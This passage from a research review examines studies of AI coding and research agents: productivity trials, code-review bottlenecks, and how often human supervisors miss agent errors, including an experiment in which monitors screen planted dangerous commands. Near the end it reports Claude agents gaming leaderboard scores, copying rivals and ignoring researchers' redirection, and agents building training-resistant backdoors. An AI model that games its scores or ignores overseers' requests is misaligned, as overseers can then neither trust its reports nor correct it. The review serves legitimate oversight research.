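METR gives further reasons to doubt the survey answers. It recruited respondents wherever it could find them, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, or perhaps because they overcorrected for it. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions about value. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and it is confident that both were exaggerating. The answers mostly agreed with one another,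 but they could still be wrong.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, estimated the gain for AI researchers from a different starting point. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not speed up the other half. In a standard economic model, their total output then rises by

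8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

Kwa also varied how easily coding and other work could replace each other in the model, and his estimate barely changed. It does depend on how much a line of code is worth. Developers in METR's first trial wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI, although the data are consistent with anything from about 1.2 to 2.6 times. Adjusting for this and for AI speeding up unimportant code the most lowers his estimate to around 2, but he settles on about 2.5.

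The model also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly between coding and other work. Kwa calls this assumption somewhat dubious because developers in the first trial kept using AI while it slowed them down. He attributes that partly to inexperience, which he does not think applies at Anthropic. His figure covers only the work of a researcher, which is one input to AI progress. In April 2026 Anthropic said that AI had increased its overall pace by well under a factor of two, and that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". This statement fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view better than the eightfold rise in code does.

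### Newer trials of agents

The best direct evidence on research comes from a small experiment that Narayanan and Kapoor helped run. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five people between them tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 published papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each person attempted ten papers, five by hand and five with Codex running GPT-5.4. Two or three people attempted each paper, at least one with the agent and at least one without, and each attempt was limited to three hours.

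Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The real gap was probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions by hand hit the time limit and none of the sessions with the agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the agent did everything after the person started it. It was most useful for getting other people's code to run, a tedious part of reproducing a paper.

This is a much bigger effect than METR found, and several things about the setting favoured the agent. The participants did not know the code, so they had a lot to do by hand, and they could judge success fairly clearly by comparing their number with the published one. The five participants had also co-written the study. More importantly for a supervisor, nobody established whether the reproductions were right. Nadgir and colleagues set out to measure the process, and the papers had no verified answers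 to check against. A supervisor who had to vouch for each result would have spent longer with the agent, and perhaps longer by hand too.

The time an agent saves on one task can also mostly disappear on the next. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, asked 54 computer science students to build a small web game. They randomly gave half the students an agent that edited their code, and the other half a chatbot that offered only short, general examples. The students with the agent finished sooner and their games met more of the requirements, but they knew much less about how their own code worked. Everyone then had to add features with only the chatbot to help, and the first group lost most of its lead. The study had no group without AI, and its agent ran GPT-4.1, now an old model. But most trials measure time only until the task is finished, so they miss any time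 people lose later because they don't understand what the agent built.

Denicola doubted that practice would have changed much, but a later study suggests it can. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, worked with four programmers at a German company that builds industrial robot systems. Each did six kinds of task on two days, eight weeks apart, once with Claude Code and once without AI. Because the company's data were confidential, the agent used an open model, weaker than the leading models, on the company's own server.

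The agent made the programmers no faster, except on a task that consisted of writing a lot of nearly identical code. Their work with it improved on the second day, especially in following the company's standards, and experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. Some of the improvement came from a change in the set-up as well as practice, because between the two days the researchers arranged for the agent to receive the programming manual and project rules automatically. The programmers had been handing over even trivial changes that they could have made faster themselves, so i + c exceeded T even without counting the agent's working time.

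Studies of whole companies suggest larger gains. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, estimate that Microsoft engineers who adopted agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The estimate does not include the hours other people spent reviewing those pull requests.

### What supervisors can know about their own time

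Supervisors' own estimates of how much time an agent saves are unreliable, even when the supervisors are experts who have just finished the work. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, concludes that gains look strongest where researchers asked people how productive they felt, while objective measurements gave more neutral and negative results.

People can also notice the burden of supervision without taking it into account. In a company survey that *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) describes, 21% of respondents complained about the burden of prompting and steering agents and 18% about that of checking their output. One said that prompting and reviewing can end up taking more time than the agent saves. Yet the people who raised these complaints did not rate their overall productivity any lower. The survey's question about hours saved also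 left out the time respondents spent on material that colleagues had made with AI, which is part of an organisation's supervision burden.

A supervisor can avoid some of this by copying METR's method on a small scale. They could list next week's tasks, estimate each one, flip a coin to decide whether to use AI on it, and time them all, including the repairs. They would have to do about half the tasks by hand, though, and the second trial showed that many people now refuse to do that, even for money. They may have good reasons, since the most productive users lose the most by stopping. But if they won't work without AI, nobody can measure directly how much it helps them. The remaining estimates will come from people's impressions, models judging other models, and counts of code.

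This matters for AI alignment research because a laboratory could easily come to believe that agents have made its safety researchers several times faster, and plan around that number, when its staff could sincerely believe it and still be wrong.

### A trial that would settle it

A better trial could give human researchers questions from strong unpublished papers, as Kirgis and colleagues did with agents, and randomly assign which researchers can use agents. Assigning people rather than single tasks would let those with agents run as many as they liked and organise their work around them. METR has considered assigning people, but warns that those who dislike the idea of being without AI are even more likely to stay away and that the results are noisier. It also suggests shorter, more intensive experiments and higher pay to keep people in.

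A trial would have to count the time of everyone involved, including the hours spent on instructions, checking and repairs, and the hours of any colleague who reviews the work. Experts who did not know which researchers had used agents would grade the results. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), a pilot with 12 researchers and no comparison group, ends with a similar list that includes verification time, independent grades and repeated sessions so that people have time to learn. The trial should also count researchers who quit, because leaving them out would bring back the problem that spoiled METR's second trial.

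Small savings would be expensive to detect. METR's first trial had 246 tasks and a confidence interval 37 percentage points wide. With that much noise, a trial would need about 1,100 tasks to detect a 10% saving four times out of five. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, the pay would be roughly $330,000. Research projects take much longer than two hours, so the same precision would cost far more. A trial would need far fewer tasks to detect a saving as large as the one Nadgir and colleagues found, so testing whether agents double the speed of research would be less expensive.

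If even that proves too costly, researchers could drop the group without AI and compare ways of supervising instead. They could randomly assign supervisors to read all of an agent's code or a sample of it, or to run one agent or five. People who refuse to give up AI might well agree to that. Such a trial would show which kind of supervision is worth the time it takes, but not how much agents speed up research.

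Neither design could rule out the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues, because the experts who grade the work might miss them too.

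## Whether checking can keep pace with what agents produce

The Microsoft engineers who merged more pull requests after adopting agents also gave their colleagues more code to review. If agents mostly shift work from the person writing the code to its reviewer, a team can produce changes much faster without getting much more done.

### A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would measure this in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the company's records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company provided them on condition that it not be named.

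The researchers compared each developer's output with the same person's earlier months, then adjusted for the change over the same period among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. They could not just compare developers who used AI with those who didn't, because the early adopters were already opening far more pull requests before they started using it. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after starting to use AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 22. The developer's output has grown 1.3 times and the colleagues' 1.1 times, so the gain from AI is 1.3 ÷ 1.1, or about 18%. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design, and call it "staggered" when people start at different times, as they did here.

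Output barely changed when the email went out. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI, and kept rising as they used it more. By April 2026, the tenth month after the email, the company had reached its target, with the average active developer opening 44.3 pull requests that month, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025.

How much of the doubling came from AI is less certain. He and colleagues' main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026, based on comparing developers only with coworkers in the same month. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. The company set no limit on spending, and its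 Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. He and colleagues therefore treat its results as an upper bound for other firms.

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer handled about twice as many on average. That probably understates the increase in workload, because the median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

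The company coped mainly by shifting review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%, overtaking human review within months of the email.

Careful human review didn't get faster. Among pull requests on which a reviewer commented, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first edit to merge before the surge and at least 73 hours in 2026, after a peak near 114 hours. The company's overall figure recovered in 2026 only because more changes skipped careful review. The official measure, merged pull requests, did not capture the delays or the skipped reviews.

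Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They can't conclude more because they had no records of outages or customer complaints, and unnoticed bugs don't lead to fixes.

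### From lines of code to released software

He and his colleagues could not see how much of the new code reached customers. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, through every stage from writing lines to releasing a finished version. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier. They avoided comparisons with non-adopters from the same year because many of them were probably using AI privately.

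The table gives the increase 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each kind of tool. A commit is a bundle of related edits that a developer saves together. The last column shows the sum of the three effects.

| Stage | Code completion | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone | All three, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 |
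| Files touched | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 1.3 |

Press accounts of this study seem to disagree because they draw on different columns. Quartz (2026) reported 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases, the figures for agents working alongside a developer. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, reported 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases, the combined figures for commits and releases.

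The pattern is clearer than the exact size of the effect on releases. Claude Code users released 29% more, but users of Codex and of GitHub's own agent hardly released more, and those estimates are imprecise. Counting releases also misses any growth in what each one contains. Commits could rise because people adopt new tools in busy periods, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by 23%, far less than the agents did. The study's data come from public projects, so they are weak evidence about companies' private software.

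O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reports a similar pattern in data from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams. Across 28 million runs, activity was high on developers' separate copies of the code but flat or falling on the main version.

Even released software may go unused. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether people have no more attention to give.

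### Why much faster writing adds so little

Suppose that writing takes 30% of the effort behind a change, reviewing takes 20%, and everything else, such as deciding what to build and releasing it, takes 50%. If agents make the writing ten times faster, output rises to

1 ÷ (0.03 + 0.20 + 0.50) = 1 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 1.4 times

If each change also takes twice as long to review, perhaps because it is longer or because nobody on the team wrote it, the gain nearly disappears:

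1 ÷ (0.03 + 0.40 + 0.50) = 1 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 1.1 times

If review takes about 2.35 times as long as before, the team's output falls back to its original level. Halving review time instead would raise output to about 1.6 times that level, more than infinitely fast writing alone could achieve (1.43 times). This is Amdahl's law again, with checking treated as a separate step that agents can slow down.

The percentages are invented, but the calculation also shows why a company might be tempted to skip review. If the team dropped review, output would rise to 1 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.9 times, close to the doubling the company had asked for. The formula counts all changes, whether or not they are correct.

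Demirer and colleagues use a more general model in which each stage combines what arrives from the stage below with fresh human effort. They fitted it to the code-completion column of the table. If the stage below produces g times as much as before and human effort stays fixed, the next stage produces

(0.75 × g⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3) times as much

The exponent of −3 comes from their estimate that extra code is a very poor substitute for the human effort needed to turn it into something finished. With unlimited code, g⁻³ is zero, and the number of files rises to at most 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, times its original level. Applying the formula to each later stage gives multipliers of 1.32 for commits, 1.20 for pull requests, 1.14 for projects and 1.09 for releases. On these assumptions, a tool that wrote unlimited code but did nothing else would raise releases by about 9%.

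Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. For example, developers can move the hours they save on writing into reviewing. The agents also did much better than the model predicted at the middle stages, which they attribute to agents helping with those stages directly. An agent that opens its own pull requests has taken over one more step, so the human bottleneck moves closer to the finished product. The next question is whether agents can take over reviewing too.

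### Whether tests and AI reviewers can replace people

Running automated tests is the easiest way to check code. In a study published in March 2026, METR examined how well passing tests predicts whether a project would accept a change. It paid four maintainers, the people who decide what code is added to a project, to judge 296 AI-written pull requests for three open-source projects. The pull requests were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports, and nearly all had passed its tests. The maintainers did not know who had written them.

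The maintainers also judged 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline, so an agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On that scale, the agents' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below their test pass rate. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for the noise in their decisions. Some rejected changes were badly written, some broke other code, and some did not fix the problem.

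METR does not claim that agents cannot do better. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old. Each agent had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks, and some may have recognised the human solutions. As the models improved, a larger share of their failures concerned style rather than whether the code worked, and better instructions might fix many of these style problems. METR thinks the gap makes the slowdown in its first productivity trial a little less surprising, since developers in that trial had to bring the code up to their projects' standards.

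An AI reviewer can judge things that tests miss. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, measured how many known bugs such reviewers find. (In a "lights-off" factory, agents write and review the code, with few or no people involved.) They gave agents 1,800 old pull requests, each containing a bug that a person had later identified, without saying that anything was wrong. Other models judged whether an agent's five most serious comments included the bug.

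On the open-source projects, the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Five months earlier, the best figure was 47.7%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The new agent also found 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed and that people noticed only after the change was merged.

This is good evidence that AI reviewers are improving quickly. The share of bugs missed fell from 52.3% to 28.1% between the two models. A team that doubled its output over those five months, with the same rate of bugs, would have let through about as many bugs as before. The company that He and colleagues studied took about a year to triple its volume, so for bugs of this kind, AI review may be improving at least as fast as the work is growing.

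But the benchmark contains only bugs that a person eventually found, and it doesn't count false alarms, which take up human reviewers' time. Performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often depended on knowing the project. Agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that involved distant parts of the code. They sometimes accepted a misleading description of a change, which is worrying if another agent wrote the description. They also rarely ran the code they were reviewing.

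Yang and colleagues conclude that people still need to review code, and they cite a controlled study of expert developers who received AI-written reviews. The experts found additional minor problems, but they did not find additional serious ones, save time or feel more confident. So an AI reviewer that catches bugs well on its own does not necessarily reduce the human reviewer's work.

### Limiting the work that comes in

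Some programmers respond by producing less. Armin Ronacher, an open-source developer, argues in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that a bigger queue does not help when work arrives faster than people can process it. If reviewers can handle ten changes a day and twelve arrive, 60 unread changes pile up in a month, and many will be out of date by the time anyone reads them. OpenClaw, the harness that Kirgis and colleagues used for their research agents, had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from contributors who aren't already trusted.

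Other teams try to make each change easier to check. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, recommends that whoever submits a change explain its purpose in a sentence or two, show evidence that it works, say which parts an AI wrote and how risky they are, and point the reviewer to the one or two places that most need human attention. He also recommends having agents split their output into small pieces. The maintainers of the OCaml programming language turned down a 13,000-line AI-written pull request because nobody had the capacity to review it, though the code was not necessarily bad.

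These rules return the work of checking to the person who runs the agent, who can best control how much it produces. They also leave a loophole, since an agent can write a convincing explanation of a change it got wrong. Evidence that a reviewer can rerun, such as a test or a recorded demonstration, is harder to fake.

Agents can review other agents' work under either approach. Ronacher thinks that if a machine writes the code, a machine should also review it, so that people see only code that has already passed. He doubts that this removes the bottleneck, because somebody still has to take responsibility for the result, which requires understanding it. He can imagine people approving fixes each morning that machines wrote and reviewed overnight, but finds this unappealing. Osmani takes roughly the same position, treating AI review as advice and leaving the sign-off to a person.

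A sensible compromise is to focus human attention where a mistake would do the most harm. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. Yang and colleagues suggest reviewing complex changes more thoroughly. Eastwood reports that Demirer suggests smaller teams and moving people to the late stages where work piles up. That shifts the limit on checking but doesn't remove it, so a supervisor running nine agents still has to ask how many results they can check properly in a day.

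### Checking research

Demirer and colleagues think their model also applies to creative work, where AI can generate candidate ideas but a person has to evaluate them and choose. They warn that their numbers may not apply to other fields. The numbers could easily be worse in research, because somebody has to read a paper to check it. Research often has no equivalent of a test suite, which can run on every change to a program with almost no effort.

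Leike compares 1,000 hours to write a conference paper with 12 to review it, so reviewing is a small share of the work when people do the writing. Once agents write the papers, reviewing becomes most of the human work, and it grows with every paper. At 12 hours each, reviewing the 117 papers that Zhang and colleagues' agents wrote would take about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks for one person. A laboratory with ten researchers who can each spare six hours a week could review five papers a week. A 12-hour review also gives only an opinion on whether the paper should be accepted at a conference. Kirgis and colleagues needed more than a hundred hours with their agents' logs to work out why the research had gone wrong.

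Research is easier to supervise than software in some ways. Every merged change to a program has to work with all the others, but a weak paper does little harm if nobody relies on it, so a supervisor can throw most papers away. Choosing which to keep is difficult, though, and the AI tool that Zhang and colleagues tried could barely tell accepted papers from rejected ones. Some research results, such as Claude's rule for Knuth's problem, are as easy to check as software. Agents can also speed up the checking, as they did for people reproducing published results in Nadgir and colleagues' experiment.

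Supervisors can also check a random sample of papers. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 31% of Claude Code's papers had results that did not match the files. If a supervisor checked ten random papers from a large batch with that fault rate, the chance of finding no mismatch would be 0.69¹⁰, or about 2%, so a small sample would probably show that the batch was unreliable. But if only 1% of the papers had a fault, ten checks would find nothing about 90% of the time, and sampling cannot identify which of the unread papers are wrong. That is a serious weakness when the papers feed into an overall safety assessment.

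Software also has a safeguard beyond review that alignment research mostly lacks, for the reasons Griffin gives. Users complain when a program fails, and developers can undo the change, so a company that reviews too little will eventually find out.

A company could test whether AI review is good enough for software by randomly assigning changes to human review, AI review or both, then counting every bug that anyone finds over the following year. It would have to count the hours spent on review too, and it could plant some bugs to see which kind of reviewer misses them. He and colleagues also want studies across several companies and over longer periods, since theirs followed one enthusiastic firm while the tools were changing rapidly.

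For research, the most useful measurement would be how many hours an expert needs to establish whether an agent's paper is right. Researchers could plant errors in some of the papers, much as Bowkis and colleagues propose, let the experts use whatever AI help they like, and repeat the test with each new generation of models. Checking is keeping pace if the hours per paper fall as fast as the number of papers rises and the experts still catch as many of the planted errors.

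## Whether supervisors notice when an agent is wrong

A supervisor can read every line of an agent's work and still miss a mistake. Psychologists and engineers were studying this problem long before coding agents existed.

### Watching a machine that usually works

In her 1983 work on the "ironies of automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can leave people with the hardest part of the work, which is monitoring a system they no longer operate (summarised in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). The less often the system fails, the less practice they get at catching the failures that remain. Later researchers found that people watch a reliable system less closely, especially when they are busy with something else, and pay less attention to a warning they have seen many times.

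According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), people who rely on an automated aid sometimes follow its advice when it is wrong and sometimes miss problems that it did not point out. A supervisor who reads only the code that an agent flags as risky can easily miss problems elsewhere, because the agent may not flag the code that contains its errors.

Inattention can cancel out much of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 4% of its tasks and the supervisor catches half of them, so 2% of tasks go wrong unnoticed. A newer agent makes serious mistakes in only 2% of tasks, but the supervisor has got used to its success and catches only a tenth of them. Now 1.8% of tasks go wrong unnoticed, though a supervisor who looked only at the agent's error rate would expect 1%. Checking less may still be reasonable, since checking takes time and each check now finds fewer mistakes.

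*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular users of AI, who said they checked its work less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some relaxed deliberately, while others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One of them noticed when the AI cited an article that did not exist.

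### What developers check and what they wave through

The 17 developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in the summer of 2025 oversaw their agents at several points. Before handing over a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete. They planned the work with the agent and broke large jobs into small ones. Afterwards they reviewed the code, the step they talked about most. They could also watch the agent while it worked, but rarely did.

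The developers took shortcuts to get through the review. Apart from relying on tests, many checked the agent's plan instead of its work, assuming it had followed the plan. They skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd. They also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." This kind of trust does little harm in a prototype, but it is riskier in research, because projects often stray into neighbouring fields, where the supervisor is least able to check the work.

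Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers take these shortcuts because agents produce too much to check exhaustively, so developers settle for checking that is good enough. These developers also gave their agents small tasks, which made it fairly safe to leave them unwatched. It would be less safe to do that with an agent that runs experiments for several days.

Reading the finished code also misses some of what an agent does. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, open a file or contact an outside service. A command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code. In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use agents about how they review code and approve actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of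 action without a close look. Of the other developers, 67% said they often did so, a difference that could easily be chance.

Developers who knew about the dangers were not more careful either. Nearly three-quarters of developers had heard of at least one security or privacy incident, or a worrying practice, involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some kind of action without a close look, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. For six of the seven kinds of action, developers working on safety-critical systems also approved requests without a close look more often than other developers did.

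Approving requests without a close look is sometimes sensible, since most are harmless, and Wu and colleagues treat it as a habit rather than a mistake. Their figures are self-reported, and METR's trials showed how wrong developers can be about their own work. But here people have more reason to hide carelessness than to invent it, so the true figures could well be higher. Wu and colleagues discarded about two-thirds of their 583 responses, mostly because people had answered too quickly to be credible.

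The same developers found supervision tiring. Although 83% said agents had reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five out of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half reported both. The most demanding activity was understanding and reviewing code they had not written. Half of the developers said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was slightly more common among those who found it draining to monitor agents while doing something else, although a survey can't show whether one caused the other.

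Usage records don't rely on people judging themselves accurately. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of millions of interactions with its models. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have switched from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

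That is a plausible reading, and many of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey described working this way. But the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors people noticed. In Anthropic's breakdown, people gave missing context or corrections in about a third of interruptions, and in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. We also can't judge whether 9% is enough without knowing how many steps had gone wrong. People were also less involved in harder work. In data from software that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, some form of human oversight covered 87% of the actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% in complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

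### Experiments with planted errors

Experimenters can plant an error and count how many people find it. The largest such experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and had them work with a coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know what was being tested.

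The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. They rejected it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 requests may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI system examines each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands. Readers can calculate from the published totals how the two kinds of check overlapped.

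| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed, probably because the ones it allowed were harder to recognise. The two checks together would have caught 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. An organisation that counts a human approver as a second, independent safeguard would overestimate its safety.

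Anthropic ran this experiment to justify making auto mode the default in its product, and the testers had less to lose than developers working on their own files. A developer who cares about a database might look harder before approving a command that would erase it. But the figure is consistent with the behavior of Claude Code's real users, who approve 97% of permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they can be critical. They may read plans more carefully because plans come less often, or because plans are more often wrong. If they then assume that the agent followed the plan, as the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study did, they do most of their checking before the work begins.

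Dissanayake and colleagues followed their interviews with an experiment on errors that are harder to see than a dangerous command. They had 36 people do Python programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code that passed them despite a hidden fault. They recorded where people looked, what they did on the screen, and signals such as heart rate.

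People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the hidden faults while feeling very confident. Some ran general checks unrelated to the fault, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed it, and others had that evidence in front of them and misread it. How much a supervisor clicks, reads or tests would therefore be a poor measure of whether the supervision works. Missing hidden faults is a particular problem in alignment research, where, as Griffin argues, the important mistakes may not cause a visible failure until it is too late.

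Security holes are also hidden faults, since an insecure program usually runs normally. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites similar research in which developers skipped critical review of AI-written code and rated it more secure than human-written code, despite evidence to the contrary.

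Designers have tried to help supervisors by showing them what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied a web-browsing agent that displays each of its steps. In the first part of the study, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised the agent on three tasks. It had to add a pizza to an online shopping cart, collect all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or broke down, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts at the pizza task, five of ten at the appetizer task and ten of twelve at the aquarium task. Participants found the record of steps long and tedious, and it sometimes misled them. In the failed pizza attempt, the agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed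 it, although the cart held only two.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work for people who had to decide whether its answer was right. A flowchart of the process did worst, and a list comparing the answer with the task's requirements did best. They used these results to design a new display that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their final judgments were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the test could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the rise in confidence suggests that supervisors' own views on whether a new tool helps them may be unreliable.

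When people accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. But an agent can describe a reasonable process and still make a small mistake in carrying it out, such as not scrolling down a page. Judging by process works better with human colleagues, who usually get sensible results when they work sensibly.

### Three research runs at Arcadia Impact

In August 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, published *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a rare account of what supervisors missed in automated research. It describes three tasks that the team gave to groups of four to six Claude agents. The agents submitted each finding as a pull request, and a program scored it on a test they could not see and posted the score to a leaderboard. The agents could read one another's submissions. A run typically lasted about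 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred pull requests.

The team had trouble judging these runs. They tried using the scores, asking the researchers and analysing the records in detail, but now prefer a method they call a check-in. They copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and question the copy, so the original carries on undisturbed. They ask what its current goal is and whether it would behave differently without competition, other agents or a leaderboard. Another model then compares the answers and the agent's behaviour with what the researcher wanted, and gives a score from 0 (working only for the measurement) to 100 (working for the intended result).

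In one run, the agents had to teach a model invented associations, such as a link between the colour red, dogs and triangles, without making the model less coherent in general. The model should supply the rest of a set when given some of its items. A researcher who knew the task well reported that the run had gone well and that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work. The score had risen steadily during the run.

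The check-ins complicated that account. Where the check-in scores dropped, the team found that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a rival, and two others had shifted their effort from the problem to the scoring. One of them said in its check-in that it was doing this because of the competition and would otherwise have stopped much earlier. None of this damaged the overall result, but the team points out that supervisors most need to catch subtle cheating, and here an expert had missed it.

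Another group of agents had to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) that further training would not remove. The agents reached the top score almost at once, which made the score useless. They then devised harder tests for themselves and used them to find a method that worked. The team calls this by far its most successful run, and thinks the agents were free to pursue what the researchers actually wanted because they could not raise their score any further.

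Another possible explanation is that the agents had a fairly clear-cut question, whether a backdoor survives further training, so an agent trying to do good work could tell when it had succeeded. The agents might have done much worse on a fuzzier task without a useful score. They had also invented their own measures, which is what worries Bowkis and colleagues, and a supervisor had to establish that those measures were sound.

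Noticing errors was hard because the agents' writing became steadily less readable. The team sees this in every run, and the agents seem to get so deep in the work that they stop writing for outsiders. Late in the backdoor run, an agent wrote that a pull request "completes the keying x meta 2x2 to isolate meta's generalization contribution". A researcher with plenty of time could decode one description like that, but not a couple of hundred. The 17 developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study relied on skimming summaries, which would not help much here.

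The last task was deliberately open-ended, and the team expected little from it. The agents had to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were picking up their opinions from Claude. Other language models judged the post because nobody could score it directly. The agents soon concluded that the scores were partly luck, and they spent most of their time resubmitting much the same text in the hope of a higher score. The post had hardly changed after about 150 submissions.

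The researchers tried to steer the agents back. They left comments asking for new ideas, changed how the score was calculated, and gave the agents a draft that a team member had been writing. Each time, the agents responded slightly and then went back to trying to raise the score. The researchers think the agents put the original instruction, to get the highest score, above the later requests to do good research. They also admit that their own choices may have encouraged the agents, since asking for evidence on only one side of a question could suggest that distortion was acceptable.

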